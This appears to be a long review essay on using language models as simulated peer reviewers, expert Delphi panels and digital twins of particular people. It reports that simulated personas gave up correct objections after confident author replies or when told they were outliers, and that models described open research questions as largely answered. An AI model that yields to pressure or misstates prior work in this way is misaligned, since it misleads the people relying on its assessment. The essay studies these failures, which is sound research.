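Gusev's results also make human reviews a less reliable benchmark. If reviewers increasingly submit model-written comments, a simulation can match those comments without resembling an expert. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) avoids this problem by taking its human reviews only from ICLR 2021 to 2024.

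### Contrasting personas

One remedy is to make the simulated reviewers disagree. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b contrasting personas and had each persona recommend whether to accept or reject each of 1,963 papers from ICLR 2025. A theorist focused on formal arguments, an empiricist on experiments and a "pedagogical" reviewer on clear explanation. A critical persona leaned towards rejection and a permissive one towards acceptance.

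They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers on which two reviewers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two reviewers who each accept half of the papers would agree on about 50% by chance, so if they agree on 75%, their kappa is 0.5.

The critical and permissive personas disagreed with the rest, with kappas near or below zero, but their verdicts contained almost no information about the papers. The conference had rejected 54.5% of the sample, and the critical persona matched its decisions 53.6% of the time, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. The permissive persona scored 46.8%, close to the 45.5% it would have scored by accepting everything. If an author asks for one harsh and one kind reviewer, their disagreement will come from the prompt rather than the paper.

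The personas with different interests were more useful. The theorist, the empiricist and the pedagogical reviewer were each right on 68 to 72% of papers. A majority vote of all the personas was right on 75%, more than any single persona. Adding a step in which the model weighed the reviews and checked their claims raised this to 82%, close to the average human reviewer's 84%. Agreement between humans and personas remained low, with kappas of 0.1 to 0.2.

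Sahu and colleagues compared verdicts, so their results do not show whether the personas made different comments. In Wu's study of 20 submissions, the ten personas' 94 comments per paper fell into about 29 groups of similar comments. The typical group came from a single persona, but groups shared by several personas averaged 3.8 of them. The personas repeated one another a good deal, but they also raised separate points, and adding more personas uncovered more of the human reviewers' concerns. Neither study ran the same neutral prompt ten times for comparison, so random variation might account for some of the variety.

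Giving each reviewer different information may work better than giving it a different character. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system that searches the literature before reviewing, so separate runs can turn up different papers and lead to different questions. Its reviews scored 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with up to 0.25 for other prompted systems and 0.43 for human committees. Models fine-tuned to write reviews scored 0.01 to 0.02.

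Simulated reviewers may also drop their objections when an author replies. When Sahu and colleagues showed the personas an author's reply to the reviews, the personas accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. The theorist, the empiricist and the pedagogical reviewer all became less accurate. The replies came from the same model and contained no new experiments, so the personas were probably giving way to confident arguments. If a simulated referee drops an objection after a student argues with it, that is not evidence that the objection was wrong.

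### New questions that sound old

Novelty was a weak point for GPT-4 in 2023 and for the AAAI-26 system in 2025. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, November 2026) reports a more specific problem in current models. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results. Zyskind then asked six current systems, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied each question, once allowing an ordinary reply and once requiring a yes or no.

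The difference between the two is the reporting gap:

Δ = 100 × [Pr(the forced answer is "no") − Pr(the ordinary answer plainly calls the question open)]

GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, a gap of 90 points. The other five systems had gaps of 30 to 62 points. Their ordinary answers rarely claimed that the question was settled. They typically called it open but described earlier work as having answered most of it.

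Those descriptions were often wrong. In three of the systems, 34 of 43 claims checked overstated how close a cited paper came to answering the question. When the systems checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. They could recognise most of the errors, but only when the request told them to make the comparison.

A closely related paper in the systems' reading lists seems to cause much of the hedging. When Zyskind replaced the closest paper with one that shared only the topic, the share of hedged answers to open questions fell from 61% to 33%. More capable models judged the questions more accurately but had larger reporting gaps, so better models alone may not fix the problem.

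These requests were for a literature check and used no reviewer personas, and other models classified the answers. A simulated referee may behave differently, particularly if prompted to criticize. But in a review, the same error could lead a student to abandon her project because she reads that earlier papers have already done most of it, even though the model would have called the question open if she had asked for a yes or no.

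Telling the model to begin with its verdict helped only a little, because the discussion that followed still made the question sound partly answered. Zyskind had more success by building the reply from the model's forced judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers. With GPT-6-Astra, this raised the share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. A student can do much the same by hand. She can ask for a yes or no in a new conversation, have the model list which parts of her question the closest paper leaves unanswered, and then read that paper herself.

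## Do simulated panels reproduce the judgements of expert groups?

Two reviewers of the same paper may comment on different parts of it, which makes their reviews hard to compare. Everyone who takes a survey answers the same questions, so researchers can compare a simulated group with a real one question by question. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) did this with an existing survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science, creating one persona for each participant.

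The survey asked participants to rate 30 statements about whether science describes the world as it really is, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The prompt for each simulated physicist gave four facts about the real one: whether their work was more theoretical or experimental, whether it was basic or applied, their field, and the number of years since they started a PhD. The prompt for each simulated philosopher gave the position the real one had chosen in the debate, such as structural realism, the view that theories capture the mathematical structure of the world but perhaps not what it is made of. The main tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model that came out before the survey's results and so could not have memorised them.

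The personas' mean rating differed from the real experts' by an average of 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the gap was 0.3 points on "Electrons exist" but reached 24.6 on a statement that general relativity is a tool for making predictions and does not reveal an underlying order of nature. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano did about as well as the older model, with average gaps of 8.6 and 8.5 points for physicists. Although the philosophers' personas included each person's own view, they matched no better than the physicists' personas.

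The simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones, which a comparison of averages doesn't show. The standard deviation was 14.7 points higher for real physicists than for simulated ones, and 12.2 points higher for real philosophers. Real answers were often scattered across the whole scale or clustered near one end, while simulated answers formed a bell shape. If half of a real group answers 10 and half answers 90, a simulated group in which everyone answers 50 has the same average, even though no real member gave an answer near 50.

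The personas were also less realist than the people, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.6 for philosophers. They correctly made physicists more realist than philosophers, but shrank the gap between the two professions from 4.3 points to 2.3. On the other hand, they were more coherent by a measure that Pizzochero and Dellaferrera define as

κ = 50 − σ

Here σ is the group average of each respondent's standard deviation across the realist and anti-realist statements, with ratings of the anti-realist ones reversed. The simulated physicists scored 7.7 points higher for coherence than the real ones and the simulated philosophers 5.0 points higher, which led Pizzochero and Dellaferrera to suggest, "provocatively", that machines are better philosophers. But a respondent who answered 50 to everything would have a σ of zero, and so perfect coherence, without holding any position. Some of the personas'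 coherence may therefore reflect their moderate answers.

### Why risk researchers want simulated experts

Researchers who study the risks of AI want to use simulated panels to estimate numbers that could affect policy, such as how much AI will add to the damage from cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to produce such estimates. Incident records rarely show what part AI played, and tests of a model's abilities do not measure how much harm those abilities would cause. Estimates therefore depend on expert judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect.

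Few people know both AI and a field such as malware well enough to give useful estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites this shortage as the reason for using language models as estimators. For the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and recruited nine. Each had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for just one of the study's nine attack scenarios.

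Some workshop participants were uneasy about simulated experts because there is so little evidence for them. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, since a language model would be estimating the dangers of language models. For example, if models in general overestimate what AI can do, a simulated panel will overestimate the risk, and adding more personas will not reveal the error. Policymakers may distrust simulated estimates even when those estimates are as accurate as human ones.

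### A Delphi study with five personas

The usual way to collect such estimates is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. A study typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced both the experts and the mediator with a language model. For cybersecurity questions, the panel had five personas: a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each received the same briefing and gave an estimate with reasons. The model then summarised the estimates and arguments without names, and the personas answered again. They compared panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, with three groups of human experts.

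In the first comparison, two panels of experts, A and B, estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with an AI's help. The question came in five versions, each naming the hardest hacking challenge the AI could solve. The two panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates came within 5.0 points of Panel A's, much closer than Panel B's did. Opus 4.1's were 12.8 points from Panel A's.

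When expert groups disagree widely, a simulation's close match with one of them is weak evidence that it would match another. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A, but Panel B was 16.6 points from Panel A, so GPT-5.1 must have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1 was probably even further from Panel B, since it tended to give higher estimates than Panel A while Panel B gave lower ones. A researcher who had recruited only Panel B would have concluded that the simulation overstated the risk.

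The expert descriptions had little effect on the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", people known for accurate predictions on many subjects, the estimates changed by 3.0 points with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 with Opus 4.1. This fits the experiment with simulated economists, in which adding biographies did not make the forecasts more accurate.

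The second comparison repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level. The personas were ice researchers, such as a glacier specialist and a modeller. For 2050 with strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, compared with the specialists' 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the specialists' figure, but Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times as high as GPT-5.1's and no longer fell short. The models' training data could have included the 2019 results, which should, if anything, have favoured them in this comparison.

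Lorenz and Fritz make a better case for simulated panels as a way to update estimates when new data arrive. Their sea-level replication with GPT-5.1 cost $17 and took 24 minutes. When they added measurements from after 2018 to the briefing, the panel's median estimates fell by 11 to 28%. No human panel could reconvene that quickly or cheaply, but there is no evidence that the new estimates are more accurate than the old ones.

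### Ransomware estimates from two studies

The third comparison used the estimates of the nine cybersecurity experts in the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues, who had already built their own simulated panel. The scenario was a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock its files and demand payment. In 2025, Murray and colleagues ran five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a single round, because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates.

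For probabilities, such as the chance that attackers get into the network, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. Quantities have no upper limit, so estimates can differ far more. The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities.

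The total risk combines both kinds of estimate:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Three of these four factors are quantities, so errors in the same direction multiply. If a simulated panel matches the experts on the chance of success but halves each of the other three, its total is one eighth of theirs. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The 6% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the panel did overall.

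The simulated estimates were also inconsistent. The experts and personas considered a series of AI systems, each able to solve a harder hacking task than the last as well as all the easier ones. Each system should therefore help attackers at least as much as the one before it. The human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily across the series, but the simulated panel's sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have judged how relevant the named task was to the attack, without fully allowing for the easier tasks the system could also do. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have prompted them to give rising numbers. They also made mistakes, and one estimated that a quantity would be only a third as large with AI as without it.

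In the two ransomware simulations, the models erred in different directions. The table gives the median second-round estimates for the most capable AI, from Lorenz and Fritz's replication.

| Estimate | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Sonnet 4.5 gave lower quantities than people did, so Murray and colleagues concluded that simulated experts tend to be conservative. But Opus 4.1, from the same company and with similar personas, gave much higher ones. Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the human experts and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. A risk researcher can therefore correct only for the bias of a particular model with a particular prompt, and only after comparing it with people.

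### Security analysts who gave different answers

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, August 2026) reports the least favourable results. The researchers surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Most questions were about the respondent's own centre, including how much of its work is automated, which kinds of AI it uses and what hinders wider use. Six models then answered as the same six people: GPT-4o, GPT-4, a DeepSeek model, a Gemini Flash model and two small Llama models. At least four date from 2023 or 2024. The prompts described the respondents' backgrounds, such as their role and sector, and each model answered ten times.

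The similarity between simulated and real answers was low, and in most cases zero. The models' answers did not resemble one another either, so the models were not all wrong in the same way. The six people also disagreed substantially with one another, so some of the low similarity to any one of them would be expected even from a real colleague.

A second test compared groups. Each model produced the answers of a simulated population, which Giarimpampa and colleagues compared with published percentages from a survey of 20 practitioners. The result depended on how they measured the difference. With p as the simulated share choosing an option, q as the human share and m as the average of the two, the measures were

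JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

χ² = Σ (p − q)² / q

The first measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, mostly reflects the overall shape of the answers. The second, chi-squared divergence, divides each squared difference by the human share, so it heavily penalises a simulation that makes a rare answer common. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and 1% of practitioners but 10% of simulated ones give the rarer answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulation scores 0.97 by the first measure (1 − JSD) and 0.55 by the second (1 / (1 + χ²)). In the study, the models looked close to the practitioners by the first measure, but most looked far from them by the second.

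The last test used yearly industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. The simulated answers matched the real ones poorly, even by the more forgiving measure. They barely followed year-to-year changes in the real answers, and they were no better for years before a model's training cutoff than for later ones. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that simulated respondents can help researchers try out a questionnaire but cannot replace experts.

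### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict arises because the studies used different measures. The favourable studies mostly report averages, while the test with six analysts measured how closely the simulations matched individuals. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also found that the similarity between a persona and the person it was based on could be limited. Their simulated physicists would have looked worse if the study had scored the whole distribution of answers, because a bell-shaped distribution is a poor match for answers scattered across the scale. However, the choice of measure does not explain all of the conflict, since the simulated and human groups in the yearly surveys matched poorly even on the measure that had previously favoured the models.

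The type of question probably matters more. A hospital manager knows from working there how far her team has automated its work, but her description doesn't include this, so the model's answer is a guess. In the ransomware study, by contrast, people and personas worked from the same briefing and estimated something none of them had observed.

An experiment by Lorenz and Fritz supports this explanation. They hid one AI system's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, and asked simulated panels to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.97 when the panels were given names and descriptions, but at −0.22 when they were not. The personas were no less expert in the second case, but they lacked the information they needed to make the estimate.

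Missing persona detail is a less convincing explanation, because the analysts' personas contained at least as much background as the physicists', whose average answers matched fairly well on four facts. More detail can help if it bears on the questions, as the interviews did in the study by Park and colleagues, but a model can infer little about a particular workplace from a job title and a sector.

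The use of older models does not fully explain the discrepancies either. GPT-3.5-turbo, which is weaker than GPT-4o, came close to the physicists' averages, and GPT-5-nano came no closer. But these results concern opinions about physics, and the two small Llama models in the security study were weak even when they were new. Current models might do better on the yearly surveys, where knowledge of the industry would help, but they would still lack information about what happens inside six particular centres unless someone supplied it.

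No study varied each of these factors while keeping the others the same, so the comparison between them is rough, but it suggests asking simulated panels about matters that a briefing can cover and asking people about their own experience.

### Two medical panels

In medicine, researchers often use expert panels to reach a consensus where evidence is limited. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) used language models to repeat a 2023 Delphi study in which 24 experts answered 180 questions about the role of AI in pathology by 2030. The experts reached consensus on 141 questions (78%). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, which the researchers ran in 2024, reached consensus on 83 to 100%, depending on the model and its settings.

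Each panel was one model answering the same question five times. The prompt printed in the paper describes the study but assigns no expert role, and the model never saw a summary of earlier answers, so the procedure had little in common with a Delphi study. The researchers also varied the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most probable word, so five runs give nearly the same answer. Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions at this setting, but that result mostly reflects the setting itself.

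At zero temperature, GPT-4o and Llama 3 reached consensus on all 39 questions on which the experts had failed to agree. A reader who saw only the simulated results would not learn that experts disagree on these questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that consensus among the runs reflects the model's consistency and is not evidence that its answers are more valid.

They also report that higher temperatures brought the models closer to the experts, because fewer differences were statistically significant. This is doubtful, since each comparison involved only five simulated answers, and a test that small is less likely to detect a difference when the answers vary more. The share of questions on which GPT-4o's median equalled the experts' hardly changed, from 46.1% at a temperature of zero to 46.7% at 0.7.

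The second medical panel used actual personas. In *Synthetic Content Validation of Pediatric Trust Instruments Using Persona-Driven Large Language Models*, Boone, Loban and colleagues (2026) developed questionnaires about trust between doctors and the families of children in emergency care or surgery. Before testing a questionnaire like this on families, researchers ask experts whether each item is relevant. Boone and colleagues put this question to three to seven people, including doctors and a patient's relative, and to personas with similar roles simulated by Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The first round took the human panel two weeks and the simulated panel two hours.

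The simulated and human panels agreed on whether an item was relevant in 89 to 100% of cases. But both panels judged nearly all the items relevant, so a panel that approved everything would also have scored well. In the second round, both panels approved every item in the doctors' questionnaire, so their agreement was 100%.

The personas agreed with one another more than the people did in seven of the eight comparisons, and the people were unanimous in the eighth. The personas also gave higher average ratings in six of the eight, though only one of these differences was statistically significant. Boone and colleagues call this "synthetic optimism" and consider it a useful complement to human caution.

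Both panels together gave a high rating to an item on whether the doctor had been honest about the child's condition. Four of the seven human experts nevertheless wanted to remove it because another item already covered whether the doctor had been transparent. Relevance ratings cannot reveal this kind of overlap, since two items can be equally relevant and still cover the same thing.

### When consensus is a warning

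The disagreements in an expert panel can be just as useful as its average. Suppose eight of ten experts put the chance of a serious failure at 5% and two put it at 60%. A simulated panel in which everyone says 16% would match their average, but a hospital or regulator relying on it would miss the most important result, that two experts may know of a danger the others have overlooked.

Agreement among personas also makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Personas run on the same model probably share much of their error, as the similarity among AI reviews of the same paper also suggests. The spread of their answers does not show how large that shared error is.

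Discussion can narrow the spread further. In the ransomware replication by Lorenz and Fritz, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round and by 0.5 after reading the mediator's summary, having moved towards their own panel's average. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after the summary, down from 4.8.

Human experts also move towards the group, but less than Opus 4.1's panel does. A measure of the differences within each panel fell by about a quarter for the human experts and by about three fifths for Opus 4.1. GPT-5.1's panel started at about a seventh of the human level, so its differences had little room to shrink.

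One persona gave up a correct answer this way. The ransomware briefing listed an average payment of $550,000 and noted that 30% of victims pay. The researchers wanted to know how AI would change the size of a payment when a victim pays. Four of the five personas in each panel started from the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing, which is about $165,000. With Opus 4.1, only the defensive security specialist understood the question as intended and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. The mediator then reported that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The specialist cut the estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

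The same specialist on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had confused the size of a payment with the chance of one. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona on both models gave a first answer within 6% of $550,000. This consensus was a good sign, because the briefing contained the answer and the question was now clear. The earlier convergence had only hidden that the personas were answering two different questions.

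Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first round and the differences between models more than by the final spread. These signs are better at identifying uncertain estimates than at measuring how uncertain they are. The models disagreed most about the number of attackers and the distant future of the ice sheets, where human estimates also varied widely. A user who has only a few minutes with an expert could ask about those questions and about the reasons given by any persona that disagreed with the rest before the mediator's summary.

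## Can a model stand in for one particular person?

A student who wants to know what her supervisor will say about a draft needs a simulation that matches that supervisor, because a panel that matches the average professor won't show where her supervisor differs. Some researchers have tested simulations of particular people by asking readers to distinguish the simulation from the real person, and others by comparing the simulated answers with the person's own. Comparing answers is the better test, but the same simulation can look excellent or poor depending on how researchers score it.

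### An imitation of Daniel Dennett

An early test with readers used a model of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote about consciousness and machine minds throughout his career. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on his works in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so the results are dated. They wanted a living philosopher who could comment on the model's answers, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, and they asked Dennett's permission first.

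The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and then to the model, collecting four of the model's answers to each question without selecting the best ones. Participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, while the researchers had expected 80%. On two questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

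The experts thus mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's about half the time, but this doesn't show that the model agreed with him. An answer about whether a robot could have beliefs may convince readers with Dennett's vocabulary and favourite kinds of example even if he would reject its conclusion, while a clumsy summary of his actual view may not convince them. The model did produce answers that Dennett would have rejected. Readers can catch such an answer only if they know his position on that exact point. The ordinary participants mostly did not, so their near-chance results reflect their limited knowledge of his views as much as the quality of the model's answers.

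### What a score of 85% means

Park and colleagues, who built twins from two-hour interviews, tested agreement directly. The first version of their study, from 2024, used GPT-4o and became known for a score of 85%. This was normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = (share of the person's answers that the twin predicts) / (share that the person repeats two weeks later)

If a participant repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and the twin correctly predicts 68% of her answers, the twin scores 68/80, or 85%, even though it got 32% of her answers wrong.

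In the current version, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the interview twins have a normalised accuracy of 87%. This is two points higher than before, but the questions changed as well as the model, so the increase does not measure progress. Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure, so most of either score can be reached without an interview.

A twin can score well without capturing how one person differs from another. Suppose a survey asks professors 100 yes-or-no questions about how to do research, and on every question 80% of them give the same answer. A twin that always gives the majority's answer will be right 80% of the time for the average professor. If professors repeat 90% of their answers when asked again, the twin's normalised accuracy is 80/90, or 89%, even though it gives the same answers for every professor.

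Suppose this professor agrees with the majority on 80 questions and disagrees on 20. A second twin, built from her writings, correctly predicts ten of her disagreements but wrongly predicts that she disagrees on ten other questions. Like the first twin, it is right on 80 questions and scores 89%, even though it has captured half of what is distinctive about her and the first twin has captured none of it.

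Researchers can avoid the problem by separately examining the answers where a twin differs from a generic respondent. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants. Their generic respondent was Opus 5.5 with no information about the person. Twins with both the interview and survey answers differed from it on 36% of answers. In those cases, the twins matched the person 67% of the time, while the generic respondent would have matched at most 25% of the time. Together with the twins' overall accuracy of 73% for this group, these figures imply that the twins found a little over half of the answers on which people differed from the generic respondent, which is evidence of real individual match but less impressive than 85%.

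Some of the researchers would benefit from a good result. Three co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth holds equity in it, though they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

### Nineteen new studies with the same people

The main evidence against digital twins comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a public data set in which each person had answered over 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other subjects, taking almost two and a half hours on average. To create each person's twin, they gave that person's answers to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to the twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms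 and willingness to share misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part.

Most of the answers were on scales, so the researchers measured accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin's and person's answers) / (length of the scale)

They also calculated the correlation across people for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

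| What the model had about each person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a generic model, and the gain over 14 demographic facts could have been due to chance. The correlation improved more, but 0.20 is still low. It means the twins' answers account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people. People's own inconsistency lowers such correlations, so even a perfect twin would not have reached 1.

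Accuracy can stay nearly the same while correlation improves, because accuracy measures how close each twin's answer is to the person's, while correlation measures how well the twins capture differences between people. Suppose two supervisors rate how ready a thesis is, and one gives it 2 out of 7 and the other 4. Generic twins that answer 3 for both are each one point off. Twins that answer 3 and 5 are just as far off, but they correctly show which supervisor is stricter. Peng and colleagues found a clear case in a question about feeling a lack of control, where adding the personal answers raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

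A student choosing which of two professors to ask for comments needs only the ranking. But if she wants to know whether her own supervisor will pass her thesis, a twin that is consistently too generous will mislead her, even if its correlation is high.

The researchers also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original answers. None did better overall than plain GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.23. These were recent models in late 2025, but stronger ones have come out since.

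### Five distortions, tested twice

Peng and colleagues describe five ways the twins distorted the people they were based on. Park and colleagues later looked for the same distortions in their own twins, so the table compares GPT-4.1 in the 19 studies with Opus 5.5 in the interview study. The Opus 5.5 results are for twins that were given both interviews and survey answers.

| Distortion | GPT-4.1, 19 new studies | Claude Opus 5.5, interview study |
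|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Twins were closer to the generic model than to their own person | Twins matched their person 73% of the time and the generic model 64% |
| Stereotyping | Twins were closer to demographics-only twins than to their person | Twins matched their person 73% of the time and demographics-only twins 69% |
| Unequal accuracy | Better for people with more education, higher income and moderate views | The gap by education was 2.7 points, less than the gap in people's own consistency |
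| Ideological bias | More favourable than people were to both humanity and technology | No partisan lean, but still more trusting of other people |
| Excessive rationality | Near-perfect knowledge and more textbook reasoning | No improvement over demographics-only twins in economic games |

The first two distortions matter most for feedback. A supervisor's twin that stays close to the generic model will raise the objections any reviewer would make. One that stereotypes will adjust those objections to her age, discipline or politics, which can be mistaken for knowledge of her. In the interview study, both problems shrank enough for the twins to resemble their own person more than anyone else, but their answers still varied less than people's. On ordered survey questions, the typical spread was 87% of the human spread.

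The fifth distortion did not shrink, and it limits how well a twin can reproduce a person's mistakes. In one of the 19 studies, the twins showed perfect knowledge of facts that the human participants often got wrong. A supervisor's twin may likewise recommend a new statistical method that she does not know.

### Similar profiles and weak individual match

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested whether twins' answers have the same statistical properties as people's. For part of the study, they used the same public data set as Peng and colleagues but ran the twins on six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. Average accuracy over 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0% across the models. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The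 low individual match in the 19 studies was therefore not peculiar to GPT-4.1. But the people and their background data were the same, so the confirmation is only partly independent.

Zhang and Ma also calculated correlations within each person, across that person's answers to several questions, and these were much higher, from medium to large. Such profile correlations are easier to achieve because nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions. If most professors care a lot about honesty and very little about fonts, a generic twin will reproduce that pattern for each of them.

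Park and colleagues' interview twins show the same difference. The second column gives the correlation within each person, and the third gives the correlation across people on the same trait or game.

| Interview twins on Claude Opus 5.5 | Within each person | Across people | People's own retest, across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five personality traits | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Five economic games | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

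A high correlation reported for digital twins may therefore reflect either the general pattern of people's answers or the differences between people. Only the correlation across people measures how well the twins match the individuals they represent.

The twins in Zhang and Ma's study also overestimated low answers and underestimated high ones. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, found the same pull towards the middle even in simulations given about 175 of each respondent's own answers, though these answers brought the simulated responses closer to the human distribution than demographic facts alone did.

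Correcting the twins' answers afterwards reduces only some errors. Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of the sample to estimate how far the twins were off on each question, then adjusted the rest. This almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people on individual questions. Similarly, if simulated supervisors always give scores one point too high, subtracting a point corrects the average but does not show which supervisor is harsher than the others.

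### Why the interview twins did better

The twins built from interviews matched individuals' survey answers more closely than the twins in the 19 new studies did. This may be partly because they ran on Opus 5.5, which is much newer than the GPT-4.1 used in those studies. But how closely the material used to build a twin relates to the survey questions probably matters at least as much.

Peng and colleagues raised this objection to the original 85% result, because outsiders could not see how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In the current version, Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview's questions, but answers still came up in conversation. They estimate that an interview states the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gives grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a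 full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences are legitimate, but they are possible only when the conversation has touched on the subject.

The economic games are a better guide to how the twins perform in situations the interviews did not cover. The same participants divided real money, and the twins used the same model and interviews, but the correlation between predicted and actual choices across people was only 0.11. Even twins given survey answers as well as interviews predicted the amounts no better than assuming everyone would behave like the average participant. People may describe their values in an interview without revealing what they will do when money is at stake.

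Commenting on a draft is somewhere between answering a survey and playing one of these games. A supervisor draws on stable opinions, some of which she has probably expressed before, but she also has to react to a text that is newer than any record of those opinions.

The relevance of the material matters more than the amount. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries did almost as well as full transcripts, so the twins mostly relied on what people said rather than how they said it. Zhang and Ma similarly found that the features most related to personality predicted it nearly as well as everything they had about a person. But a random fifth of an interview still covers many subjects, and a model would learn little about a supervisor's views on sampling from 24 minutes about her childhood.

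### Famous writers and local supervisors

Famous people are the easiest to simulate because they have left the most material. *InterviewSim* (2026) builds simulations of real individuals from public interviews and tests them against answers from held-out interviews. Researchers can do this for a well-known author without asking for new data.

A local supervisor has usually published some papers, but they may be poor evidence of how she comments on drafts. Co-authors wrote parts of them, referees changed others, and the finished text does not show which of a student's early ideas she would have rejected. Her actual feedback is in emails, margins and conversations, which the model has no access to. A student who wants a model to stand in for her would probably do better to supply ten old sets of her comments than ten of her articles, because the comments are much closer to the task. No study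 discussed here compared the two.

Even good material goes out of date. Zhang and Ma tested twins on surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Adding the date and recent events to the prompt hardly changed the twins' accuracy, although the models usually recognised the information. A supervisor's twin may therefore still recommend a method she has stopped trusting since her last paper, unless the student knows about the change and describes it.

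The greater difficulty is that a student may most want a particular person's advice on the points where that person disagrees with the field. Any simulated reviewer can give her the standard objections. She goes to this supervisor because the supervisor, for example, distrusts a popular questionnaire or thinks a widely cited study addressed the wrong question. Twins that are pulled towards the generic answer tend to lose such opinions, and because the opinions are rare, a twin can lose them and still have high overall accuracy.

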